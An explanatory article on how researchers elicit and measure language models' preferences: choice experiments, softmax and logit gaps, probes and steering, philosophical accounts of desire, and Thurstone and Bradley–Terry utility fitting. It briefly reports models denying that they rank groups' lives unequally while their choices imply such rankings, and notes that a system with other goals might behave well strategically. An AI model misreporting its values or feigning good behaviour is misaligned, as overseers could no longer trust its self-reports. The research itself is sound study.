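# Eliciting Values from AI Systems: Stated Preferences and Internal Utility Representations

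## What does it mean to ask what an AI system values?

Eliciting values from a trained AI system means trying to find out which tasks or outcomes it tends to pick over others, and whether anything inside it accounts for the pattern. Researchers borrow most of their vocabulary from economics and decision theory, which have long inferred what people want from their choices and their answers to questions. Nearly all the recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. The values at issue are the model's own, which may differ from those of its developer or its users.

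Suppose an experimenter asks a language model to choose between two tasks, explaining how vaccines work (task A) and recommending a washing machine (task B). She asks 100 times, each time in a fresh conversation, and swaps the order of the options in half of the conversations. The model picks task A 80 times. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on 20 models, which had to name their choice on the first line of the response and then carry it out. Requests for recommendations ranked low for all 20, and requests to explain a concept ranked high for nearly all.

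The 80% could reflect a general tendency to favor teaching over shopping advice, or just the wording of the two options. It could also reflect the character that training has taught the model to play. Researchers also disagree about whether a preference is only a tendency to produce some outputs rather than others, or whether the network stores something like a score for each option and uses it to choose.

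The practical reason to ask what a model values is largely to predict its choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that a person who delegates decisions to a model cannot spell out her preferences for every case it will meet, so the model's defaults fill the gap. They had twelve models choose between investment portfolios without telling them how much risk to accept. All twelve were risk averse, but to different degrees, so models from different companies chose different portfolios from the same menu. If the 80% reflects a general lean, it should also show up in situations the experimenter never tried, but there is no reason to expect that if it reflects the wording.

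Another worry is that AI systems may have goals nobody intended. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that the risk from an AI system depends on its propensities, including its goals and values, as well as on its capabilities. Some of what Wang and colleagues found is hard to trace to any developer's intention. At matched output lengths, the models they studied were usually more likely to choose the shorter version of a job when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, although developers have a commercial reason to want tedious work done. The origin of this tendency is an open question, since Wang and colleagues had no access to the models before the later stages of training.

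Asking a model what it values is a shortcut that works only if its account of itself is reliable. Mazeika and colleagues report that models deny, when asked directly, that they rank one group's lives above another's, but the trade-offs the researchers computed from the models' answers to many either-or questions implied such rankings. Both the denials and the either-or answers come from the same models, and further evidence is needed to show which better predicts what a model will do.

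### From prompt to choice

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a positive number that whoever runs the model can usually set. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A sample is an output drawn this way. The model's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each output in each situation.

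If the experimenter allows only "A" or "B" as an answer, the model's choice is a single draw. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model has an 80% probability of picking task A and a 20% probability of picking task B, ignoring any effect of the order of the options. The odds are then four to one, which corresponds to a gap between the two logits of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. If only the temperature changes, to 0.5, the same gap gives odds of sixteen to one, and the model picks task A about 94% of the time. At 2, the odds fall to two to one, or about 67%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking task A approaches 100%.

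The network is identical in all of these runs, so the 80% depends partly on a sampling setting outside the network. The logit gap is a better candidate for a measure of how the model itself responds to this prompt. The count is also only an estimate of the underlying probability. If the true rate were 80%, repeating the experiment would usually give a count between 72 and 88.

Researchers can read the gap directly in open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. Buchanan and Foster did this, and for closed models they estimated the gap from repeated samples. They also prove that the softmax rule has the form of a random utility model, in which choices depend on utilities plus random noise, with the logits in the place of the utilities. This proof doesn't by itself show that a model has preferences, because it applies to every token the model draws, including the next word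 of a soup recipe. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat a stable preference as a further hypothesis, which they test by checking whether choices stay consistent across prompts.

The one-draw picture fits only models that answer at once, like those Buchanan and Foster studied. Many current models write out reasoning first, and each draw along the way can shift the text towards one task. By the time such a model answers, the probability of "A" may be close to 0 or 100%. An 80% rate would then be an average over many different chains of reasoning, and the logit gap might not be 1.39 at any point in the computation.

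Training sets the numbers that the network uses to compute its logits. In the first phase, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a vast amount of text. In post-training, developers train it further, typically on example conversations and on rewards for good answers, until it behaves as a helpful assistant. Human-like behaviour does not seem to need post-training, according to the *persona selection model*, a theory from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The theory holds that a network learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, the 80% may be a fact about the Assistant, and the same network might choose the washing machine when playing another character. The theory leaves open whether the network has any source of agency apart from the persona.

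### Preference and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "the agent prefers X to Y." So a preference doesn't tell us how the agent evaluates either option on its own. A model that picks the vaccine task 80 times might rank both tasks far below a third it wasn't offered.

"Values" is a broader term than "preferences." *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a list of preferences leaves out much of what motivates them. The same point applies to AI models. One model might avoid the washing machine because it has no current prices, another because its training discouraged product endorsements, and both could score 80%. Most experiments measure preferences and treat them as evidence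 about values.

Decision theorists write $X \succeq Y$ when an agent finds X at least as good as Y, and they usually ask that preferences meet two conditions:

- **Completeness.** For any two options, $X \succeq Y$ or $Y \succeq X$. If both hold, the agent is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If $X \succeq Y$ and $Y \succeq Z$, then $X \succeq Z$.

The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Someone who strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay a little each time to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and so ends up with B again and less money. A language model can show such a cycle too, if "prefers" means picking an option more than half the time.

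Completeness is harder to test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) observes that if preferences merely represent dispositions to choose, completeness holds automatically, provided the agent has to choose something. If preferences are judgments about which option is better, an agent may have no judgment about some pairs. A forced-choice question, which allows no neutral answer, produces an "A" or a "B" in either case. A model that splits 50–50 could be indifferent between the two options or have no ranking of them.

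A utility function assigns a number to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers. For a finite set of options, one exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. The numbers in such an ordinal utility function show only the order of the options, so averaging them makes no sense. For example, a gamble with an even chance of an option with utility 2 or one with utility 4 averages 3, while a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four options in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so it now has the higher average.

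To measure how much better one option is than another, Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, turned to lotteries. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery with some chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, and adjust the chance until she no longer minds which she gets. Say this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4, because the lottery is worth $\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 1$. This calculation assumes the expected-utility property, by which the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

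$$U(L) = \sum_k p_k\,U(o_k)$$

The result is a cardinal utility function. Its zero point and unit are still arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius, but the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are now fixed. For example, putting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 would move Bangkok to 4.

The 80% does not measure strength of preference in this sense. A strong preference with a lot of noise and a mild one with little noise can produce the same split, so inferring strength from how often the model chooses an option requires an assumption about the noise. Applying the traveller's method would require a different experiment, in which the model chooses between getting one task for certain and a gamble over two others.

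### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish revealed preference data, which record what people choose in actual markets, from stated preference data, which record what people choose in hypothetical situations described in a survey (Carson and Czajkowski, *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation*). The price of a house near a quiet park is evidence of revealed preference, and an answer to "how much would you pay for a quieter park?" is evidence of stated preference. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, with no reference to mental states, though most economists have not gone that far.

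The distinction between stated and revealed preferences is harder to draw for a language model, since its survey answers and its actions may both be text. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) use "stated" for the principles a model gives in response to general prompts and "revealed" for its decisions in concrete scenarios, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley. Wang and colleagues object that the trolley scenario is just as hypothetical as the principle, and they reserve "revealed" for choices that have consequences for the model. Mazeika and colleagues use forced choices between described states of the world and call their data mainly stated preferences.

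By the economists' standard, then, the two-task case gives a stated preference if the conversation ends at "A", and something closer to a revealed preference if the model must go on to explain vaccines. It is not a clear case of revealed preference because experiments on people usually use money as the stake, and the subjects are known to want money. Wang and colleagues make the chosen task itself the stake, and their research is partly trying to find out whether doing one task rather than another matters to a model in any comparable way.

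### Looking inside the network

The evidence so far has come from models' outputs. Researchers can also examine a network's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes while processing a prompt. A linear probe tests what information these activations carry. The researcher records the activations $h$ for many options, fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$ predicts some quantity of interest, and checks the predictions on options left out of the fitting. Mazeika and colleagues fitted probes that use a model's activations on the description of an outcome to predict the utility they had estimated from that model's choices. A probe that predicts well shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, since activations also encode many properties that merely correlate with the model's choices, such as how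 technical a task sounds.

Steering tests whether a model uses a particular direction in its activation space. The researcher picks a direction, often one found by a probe, adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model processes the prompt, and observes what the model does. In the two-task case, she could add the "high utility" direction at the words describing the washing machine. If the model's rate of picking the vaccine task fell from 80% to 30%, the direction would have some causal influence on the choice. She would still have to rule out cruder effects, such as the added vector making the model more likely to repeat whatever words it was applied to.

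## Are a model's preferences dispositions or utilities stored inside it?

A steering experiment can show that some direction in a network's activations affects which task the model picks. Whether this counts as finding a preference depends on what a preference is.

On the dispositional account, a model's preferences are its tendencies to produce some outputs rather than others. The model prefers explaining vaccines to recommending a washing machine if it would pick the vaccine task more often than not over a stated range of prompts. A tendency can exist without ever showing, as a glass can be fragile and never break, so the account covers prompts that nobody has tried. It does not specify how the network produces these choices.

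The stored-utility account adds a claim about mechanism. The network computes a quantity $v(x)$ for each option $x$ that represents how good the option is, and the choice depends on it:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = F\big(v(x) - v(y)\big)$$

Here $F$ is any function that rises with the gap between the two values and equals 1/2 when the gap is zero. The value $v(x)$ has to stay the same whichever option $x$ is compared with, and changing it has to change the choice.

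The logits don't fit this description, although Buchanan and Foster treat them as utilities. The network computes each logit after reading the whole menu, and the logit belongs to a label, such as "A", rather than to a task. When the experimenter swaps the two tasks, the logit for "A" concerns a different task, whereas a stored utility would move with its task.

A model with stored utilities would also have the matching dispositions, so both accounts can be true of the same system. Researchers disagree about whether stored utilities underlie the dispositions. Mazeika and colleagues take the growing coherence of language models' choices as a sign that the models have value systems that shape their decisions, rather than merely parroting opinions. Nottingham, in *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*, came to doubt this after a year of trying to extract utility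 functions from language models. A Markov chain is a system that moves from state to state with certain probabilities. In this view, a model has some probability of producing each next output in each situation, and those probabilities need not come from a single ranking.

Philosophers have long defended dispositional accounts of human desire. For Robert Stalnaker (1984), a person desires an outcome if she is inclined to do whatever would help to produce it, supposing that what she believes is correct. A choice alone therefore doesn't reveal a desire, because it also depends on beliefs. A model might pick the vaccine task because it favours teaching, or because it believes the experimenter is hoping for that task. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *AI Wellbeing* that many dispositionalists also count cognitive dispositions, which are tendencies to move into other mental states.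 A desire for coffee, for example, may include a tendency to notice cafés. So a dispositionalist can consider what happens inside the system as well as its outputs.

### Desires as good explanations

Interpretationism, associated with the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, is closely related to the dispositional account. Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) describes it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions that cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to derive.

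An apple's "desire" to fall does badly by this standard, because we can't tell in advance when the apple will want to fall. A person's desire for coffee does well because it predicts that she will buy a cup, stop after several, and may want another tomorrow, which nobody could work out in practice from the physics of her atoms. People can also be wrong about which explanations are good. Someone who talked for an hour with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, might credit it with desires, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that treating it as a lookup table predicts its replies better, including its mistakes.

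Lederman and Mahowald think there is an interpretationist case for granting language models beliefs and desires. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may go on to list that Lu teaches, holds office hours and reads French. We can predict most of this by saying that the model believes Lu is a French history professor, while an explanation from the weights and the training data would be correct but too long to be practical. No particular neuron has to correspond to the belief. Lederman and Mahowald don't expect better tools for looking inside networks to undermine the case, since neuroscience hasn't shown that people lack desires. But if a model gave radically inconsistent answers about everything, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs.

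In the two-task experiment, an interpretationist would compare the hypothesis that the model prefers teaching to giving shopping advice with the hypothesis that it picks whichever option contains the word *explain*. Rewording the options would soon show which better predicts the model's choices, with no need to examine the network's internals.

Internals can still matter to an interpretationist. ELIZA doesn't count as having desires because its mechanism explains its behavior better than desires would. If researchers found that a language model chose between tasks by some equally simple trick, that would count against its having desires too. Lederman and Mahowald's argument therefore depends partly on the unproven assumption that no explanation of a large network's workings will be both accurate and easy to use.

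Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise the different problem that several interpretations can predict behavior equally well. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. More experiments, such as swapping the cheese, could narrow this down, but there are always finer distinctions to draw. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes the fit between a system and the model someone uses to interpret it, and isn't an objective property of the system. Many interpretationists could accept this, but it is harder to accept for anyone who hopes to discover the one utility function a model has.

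### Planners and trained policies

For some machines the answer is clear from the design. A chess program can consider each legal move, predict the positions that could follow, score those positions and play the move with the best prospects. In general, such a planner picks the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(s)$$

where $P(s \mid a)$ is its predicted probability of outcome $s$ after action $a$, and $U(s)$ is the score. The stored-utility account is true of this program because its programmer wrote $U$ into it.

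*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, by Beren Millidge, distinguishes two ways a system can find good responses. In direct optimisation, the system works out the best response afresh in each new situation. In amortised optimisation, training produces a function that maps situations straight to good responses, so most of the computation happens during training and each later use needs little. An amortised chess player would need to see millions of games, while a direct optimiser needs only the rules and a lot of computing power. Most of today's machine learning is amortised, including the training of language models. When developers reward such a system, the reward changes the policy during training, but the policy need not compute or pursue the reward afterwards.

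The distinction between planners and trained policies only partly matches the one between stored utilities and bare dispositions. Q-learning, one of Millidge's examples of an amortised method, trains a network to estimate how much future reward each action will bring, and the system then typically takes the action with the highest estimate. It has a stored score for every action even though it does no planning. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, was a hybrid that searched through possible moves but used a trained policy to suggest them and a trained network to estimate the value of positions. Millidge suspects that advanced AI will be a mostly amortised hybrid, as people seem to be when they act on habit in familiar situations and plan in unfamiliar ones.

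A planner might also form inside a trained policy, if solving each problem from scratch were the best way to produce good answers. Millidge thinks this is hard within a single pass through a network, because the pass has a fixed length and search takes many repeated steps. But a language model makes one pass per token and can read its own earlier output, and Millidge regards written-out reasoning as a basic form of planning. A model that lists the merits of two tasks before choosing is weighing them, but possibly in the text rather than in any lasting store of values.

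Millidge has also argued that advanced systems which plan in the real world will have to learn their utility functions, because nobody could write one by hand. If a machine meant to maximise the number of paperclips is scored on what it observes, paperclips out of view don't count, and it does best by keeping a heap of them in view. If it is scored on its internal picture of the world, the designers have to know in advance what concepts that picture will use, and those may change as the machine learns. Chess avoids this problem because the rules are fixed and a program can compute who has won. Elsewhere, the system has to learn from examples which states are good, and it can learn wrongly. Planning makes such errors worse, because a planner searches for the plans that score highest, and some plans score highly only because of errors in the learnt function.

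Millidge admits that this is not a proof. The argument also applies only to systems that evaluate possible futures, so it doesn't show that a language model choosing between two tasks has any utility function. A learnt utility function may also not be a separate part of the system. *The AI is the model*, a post on the difficulty of teaching human values to an AI, argues that a utility function over whole histories of the world would be too big to build. The planning process would instead have to use the system's abstract model of the world repeatedly, and training all the parts together would adapt them to one another until values and planning could not be cleanly separated.

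Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2022) says in *Descriptive vs. specifiable values* that an agent may have no component that constitutes its values. In his view, many built-in things help determine people's behaviour, but none of them is the value component. He says we can talk about an agent's values to describe it compactly, for example in order to help it, or to work out what made it push the world in one direction and how to make it push in another. If an agent has an explicit utility function, anyone who wants a different result can change the function. But a description that perfectly predicts an agent's behaviour may not show what to change.

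### A table or 500 scores

The same gap between describing choices and explaining them shows up in a much simpler case. Suppose an experimenter has 500 tasks and tests a model on every pair. The number of pairs is

$$\frac{500 \times 499}{2} = 124{,}750$$

One system could store its choice for each pair of 500 tasks in a table. Another could store a score for each task and pick whichever task has the higher one. If the table is filled in using those scores, the two systems will give the same answers to all 124,750 questions, however often the experimenter repeats them.

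Scores also constrain choice probabilities. Suppose the model picks the vaccine task over the washing machine with odds of four to one, and the washing machine over sorting a list of words with odds of two to one. If its choices follow scores through the softmax rule at temperature 1, the scores could be 1.39 for the vaccine task, 0 for the washing machine and −0.69 for sorting. The model must then pick the vaccine task over sorting with odds of eight to one, or about 89% of the time. A table that lists a separate probability for each pair could hold any figure for that last pair, including 89%.

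When there are many tasks, few of the possible tables of pairwise choices match a ranking by score. With three tasks and no ties, six of the eight possible tables match a ranking and the other two are cycles. With 500 tasks, there are $2^{124{,}750}$ possible tables, and only about $2^{3{,}767}$ of them match a ranking. So if a model's choices fit a ranking, or come close, we shouldn't believe that the entries arose independently. A ranking also takes only about 3,767 bits to record, compared with 124,750 for an arbitrary table. Real tasks are also endlessly varied, so no table could cover them all.

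Some evidence suggests that networks move towards compact solutions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) cites an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network learning modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The network first memorised its training examples, scoring 100% on them but poorly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learnt a general method, and it then lost the memorised answers.

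None of this proves that a model has scores. A network with billions of parameters has room for a table of 124,750 entries, and Nanda's network did memorise first. If the rewards in training followed a consistent set of scores, the network could also have learned a consistently ordered table from them without storing the scores themselves.

There are also compact designs with no scores in them. Suppose the model's choices depend on a few features of each task, such as how long it is and how tedious, listed as $x_A$ for task A and $x_B$ for task B, with weights $w$. Then

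$$w \cdot x_A - w \cdot x_B = w \cdot (x_A - x_B)$$

On the left, the network weighs up each task separately and subtracts one score from the other. On the right, it compares the tasks feature by feature and weighs the differences. The answers agree for every pair of tasks, including tasks that nobody has thought of yet. But a network that compares feature by feature never holds a number for how good either task is. Its behaviour has a utility function and its internals don't. (Formal results go further still, and show that behaviour can fit many different utility functions.)

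### Representations and the disposition to act

Representationalists, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, think that a desire requires an internal state, not just a pattern of behaviour. The state must have a content, such as *that there be a party*, and must cause behaviour in roughly the way common sense expects of desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI agents easily meet these conditions. In a simulated town called Smallville, researchers gave language-model agents text files for their memories and goals. One agent's file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the agent invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like. The goal written in the file had a content and influenced what the agent did.

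This is a stored desire but not a stored utility, because the sentence doesn't specify how much the party is worth compared with, say, finishing a day's work. So a representationalist can be right about desire even if no network contains anything like $v(x)$.

For a language model without such files, Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether it has internal representations of the world and whether it has robust dispositions to act. They consider the evidence for representations strong. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could tell from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But a utility would have to represent how good a state of the world is, which a representation of the board does not do.

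Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on dispositions to act inconclusive. Coding agents make plans, run tests and try again when something fails, which looks like pursuing a goal. But the user sets that goal, most sessions start with no memory of earlier ones, and the tendencies that post-training creates may be shallow and easy for a prompt to override. They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat, because a small change of wording can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as working towards anything in particular.

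They sketch two replies. The first is that each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own desires. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly holds that we talk to "quasi-agents" tied to individual conversation threads. If that is right, the 100 fresh conversations of the two-task experiment sampled 100 agents, and the 80% is closer to a poll result than to a measure of one agent's strength of preference. The second is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may produce the varied outputs. The model could then still be said to have desires, but the 80% would be evidence about what the model predicts users will like.

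Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier to settle for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers can inspect every number in a network. Rajcic and Søgaard are much less hopeful, because two systems can pursue the same goal by entirely different internal means and so may have no common signature to look for. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learnt. The classifier did no better than chance. The analogy to language models is weak, since the networks were simple classifiers with little that could count as a preference. Still, the result is a good reason not to expect a method that finds utilities in one model to work unchanged in the next, though it doesn't rule out finding a utility in the activations of a particular model.

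### Four tests

If the accounts differ in what they lead us to expect, experiments can put pressure on them.

The simplest experiment is to fit scores to some of the 124,750 pairs of tasks and predict the model's choices on the rest. If the choices came from a table of independent entries, the predictions would be right about half the time. Predicting choices about tasks that were in none of the fitted pairs is harder. A list of 500 scores doesn't cover a 501st task, so the researcher needs a rule for computing a task's score from its description. Success would rule out a literal table, but not a network that compares tasks feature by feature.

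Stability across contexts is a second test. Nottingham, borrowing a distinction from Daniel Paleka, calls preferences strong if they persist through reasonable changes of wording, framing and context, and weak if they are averages over many trials that flip when conditions change. If a model consults the same stored utilities every time, its preferences should be strong. Buchanan and Foster tested models for coherence about the economic content of a choice and for indifference to its irrelevant features, and found that a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Nottingham also objects that a model's outputs are random, but this objection is weaker, since random utility models allow for noise. Instability doesn't refute the stored-utility account outright either, because a change of context may change the persona, and each persona could have its own utilities.

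Preferences should also transfer to other behaviour. People show that they value something by working for it, and choosing between two options on a page gives a model no chance to do this. *Do LLMs have desires?* describes telling a model that an outcome will come about if it performs well on a task, then checking whether it does better for outcomes it ranked highly. Pairwise choices alone give no reason to expect that it would. A negative result is hard to interpret, however, because the model may be unable to vary its effort. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes more generally that failure can reflect a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal. Good behaviour is also ambiguous, since a system with different goals may behave well when that serves them.

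The most direct test is to change the supposed utility and watch the choices. Changing one entry in a table affects only that pair, while changing one task's score affects all 499 pairs that include it and no others. If a researcher raised the washing machine task's score by 1.39, the model should pick it over the vaccine task 50% of the time instead of 20%, and over sorting words 89% of the time instead of 67%. Its choices between vaccines and sorting should not change. There are candidates for such a stored score. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* fitted utilities to choices among tasks from a pool of 10,000 and looked for traces of those utilities in the activations.

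If a model passed all four tests, a sophisticated dispositionalist could accept every result and keep her account. Dispositions usually have a physical basis. Sugar dissolves because of its molecular structure and salt because of a quite different one, but both are soluble. She could likewise say that $v(x)$ is the basis of this model's preferences, not the preferences themselves, and that a second model that compared tasks feature by feature and made all the same choices would have the same preferences without $v(x)$. Lederman and Mahowald make a similar point about aliens, who could plausibly have beliefs and desires despite an entirely different internal architecture. The dispositionalist could even count the tendency to compute $v(x)$ among the model's cognitive dispositions.

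The drawback of this reply is that no discovery about a network's internals could count against her account, so the argument becomes largely about what to call a "preference". A developer would still have reason to care whether a model stores utilities, because she could then make a task more attractive relative to every alternative by raising a single number.

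## How is a utility function calculated from a model's answers?

Researchers can fit a score to every option from a model's choices, without knowing how the network produces them. Mazeika and colleagues did this for 23 language models, 18 of them open-weight, using a procedure that several later studies follow. They wrote short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They had each model choose between pairs of these outcomes, then looked for 500 scores, one per outcome, that would account for the choices.

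Mazeika and colleagues showed the model two outcomes, A and B, and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to reply with one letter. They asked each question 20 times at temperature 1, ten times with the outcomes in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

A model that answers "A" all 20 times has picked each outcome ten times, because each is option A in half of the prompts, so its recorded rate is 50%. Mazeika and colleagues count this as indifference, and they have some evidence for it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when the sum was $1,000.

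### From choice rates to distances

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to turn such rates into a scale in 1927. In his model, an option's utility varies from one comparison to the next. Each time, the option gets a value drawn from a bell curve, and the chooser picks whichever option has the higher value. If option $x$ has mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}\right)$$

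where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below $z$. A computer adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted rates come as close as possible to the observed ones. The means then serve as the utilities.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes noise of a slightly different shape, which gives a simpler formula:

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{u_x}}{e^{u_x}+e^{u_y}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_x-u_y)}}$$

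This is the softmax rule for two options at temperature 1. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) credits Ernst Zermelo with introducing it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry with formalising it in 1952. Equivalently, the difference between two options' utilities is the logarithm of the odds that the model chooses the first over the second.

Suppose a model picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. The gaps are

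$$u_A - u_B = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39, \qquad u_B - u_C = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

If C has utility 0, then B has 0.85 and A has about 2.2. The formula then predicts that the model will pick A over C about 90% of the time, although nobody has asked it to choose between them. Thurstone's formula, with every standard deviation set to 1, puts A 1.19 above B and B 0.74 above C, and predicts 91%.

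A scale can fail on the third pair. If the model picked C over A 60% of the time, its choices would form a cycle, and no set of scores could fit them. If it picked A over C 75% of the time, the ranking would hold but the scale would still fail, because C ranks below B and so A should beat C at least as often as it beats B. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity, and Bradley–Terry choices always satisfy it.

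Thurstone's model can fit a wider range of answers if each option can have its own standard deviation. If C's is five times as large as A's and B's, then from the same 80% for A over B and 70% for B over C, the model predicts only 78% for A over C. Mazeika and colleagues used this version, so they had to fit 1,000 numbers for each AI model, a mean and a variance for each of 500 outcomes.

### What the noise measures

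Noise in a model's answers helps us estimate the distances between options. If a model always picked A over B and B over C, we would learn the order of the three options but nothing about the distances, because any sufficiently large gaps would fit. We can infer a gap of 1.39 between A and B because 20% of the answers go to B; a gap of 3 would make the model pick A 95% of the time. The distances are therefore measured relative to how much the model's choices fluctuate.

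The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for a utility function built from lotteries. Fang and colleagues note that researchers usually fix the zero point by making the utilities sum to zero or by giving one option the value zero, so a negative score doesn't mean that the model dislikes an outcome.

The unit of utility depends on the formula. An 80% chance of choosing one option over another is a utility gap of 1.39 under one formula and 1.19 under the other. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which applies a similar procedure to 500 items, fixes each item's standard deviation at 1, which sets the unit by convention. Temperature also stretches or shrinks the scale. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities hardly changed with temperature in the two models they checked, with correlations above 0.99, but a uniform stretch wouldn't affect a correlation.

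The order of the options is not arbitrary, and the relative sizes of the gaps between their utilities are nearly the same with either formula. In the example, both formulas give a gap between A and B that is about 1.6 times the gap between B and C.

Utilities are harder to compare between models. A larger gap between two outcomes in one model may only mean that its choices are less noisy. Mazeika and colleagues also point out that their questions don't specify what the model should assume is already true. A model that believes cancer has already been cured might give a low utility to the observation that cancer has been cured, even if it values a cure as much as other models do.

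### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Asking a model about all 124,750 pairs 20 times each would take about 2.5 million questions, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about 8,965 pairs, or 7% of them. They first paired each outcome with two others at random and fitted utilities to the answers. They then repeatedly added batches of up to 500 new pairs and refitted the utilities. They favoured pairs whose fitted utilities were close together and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. A smaller study can ask about every pair. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers 144 scenarios and asks the model about all 10,296 pairs ten times each.

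A model's answers give more information about the distance between two options when the options are close in utility. Buchanan and Foster show that the information in an answer is proportional to $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 for an even split, 0.16 at 80% and 0.01 at 99%. If a model prefers the kayak to the asteroid 20 times out of 20, its true rate could be 95% or 99.9%. The distance between the kayak and the asteroid has to come from a chain of closer comparisons, just as the distance from A to C came from two shorter steps.

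For the final test, Mazeika and colleagues used pairs they had left out of the fitting. They drew these pairs at random because the adaptive rule would have chosen mostly pairs of options with similar utilities.

### How well the scores predict choices

GPT-4o's fitted utilities correctly predicted which outcome it would favour in 92.0% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated chooser that answered at random. Even a utility maximiser with noisy choices would fall short of 100%, because its choice between two outcomes of equal utility would be random.

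Across the 23 models, accuracy rose with capability, with a correlation of 0.756 between accuracy and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The method still works on newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports 28 fits, each for one model and one kind of outcome, and every fit correctly predicted more than 85% of held-out choices.

More capable models were also more decisive. On average, GPT-4o gave 90.3% of its answers to the outcome it favoured. The random chooser averaged 58.7% rather than 50% because 20 coin flips seldom split exactly ten–ten. A decisive model could still have circular preferences, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A every time.

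Mazeika and colleagues therefore counted cycles among random triples of outcomes. The rate was about 33% for the random chooser and fell steeply as models became more capable. They write that it falls below 1% in the largest models, but the figure they give for GPT-4o works out to about 2.5%. At either rate, GPT-4o's choices come close to a single ranking.

The rankings of capable models were also more alike than those of weak models. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping text. If so, the utilities partly reflect that shared text, and we can infer little from that part about any particular developer's choices.

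### Do the distances mean anything?

The 92.0% figure reflects only the direction of each choice, so a ranking of the 500 outcomes with no distances between them could score just as well. To test the distances, Mazeika and colleagues used lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0. They treated each lottery as another option, estimated its utility from the model's choices, and compared this estimate with the expected utility of the lottery's prizes.

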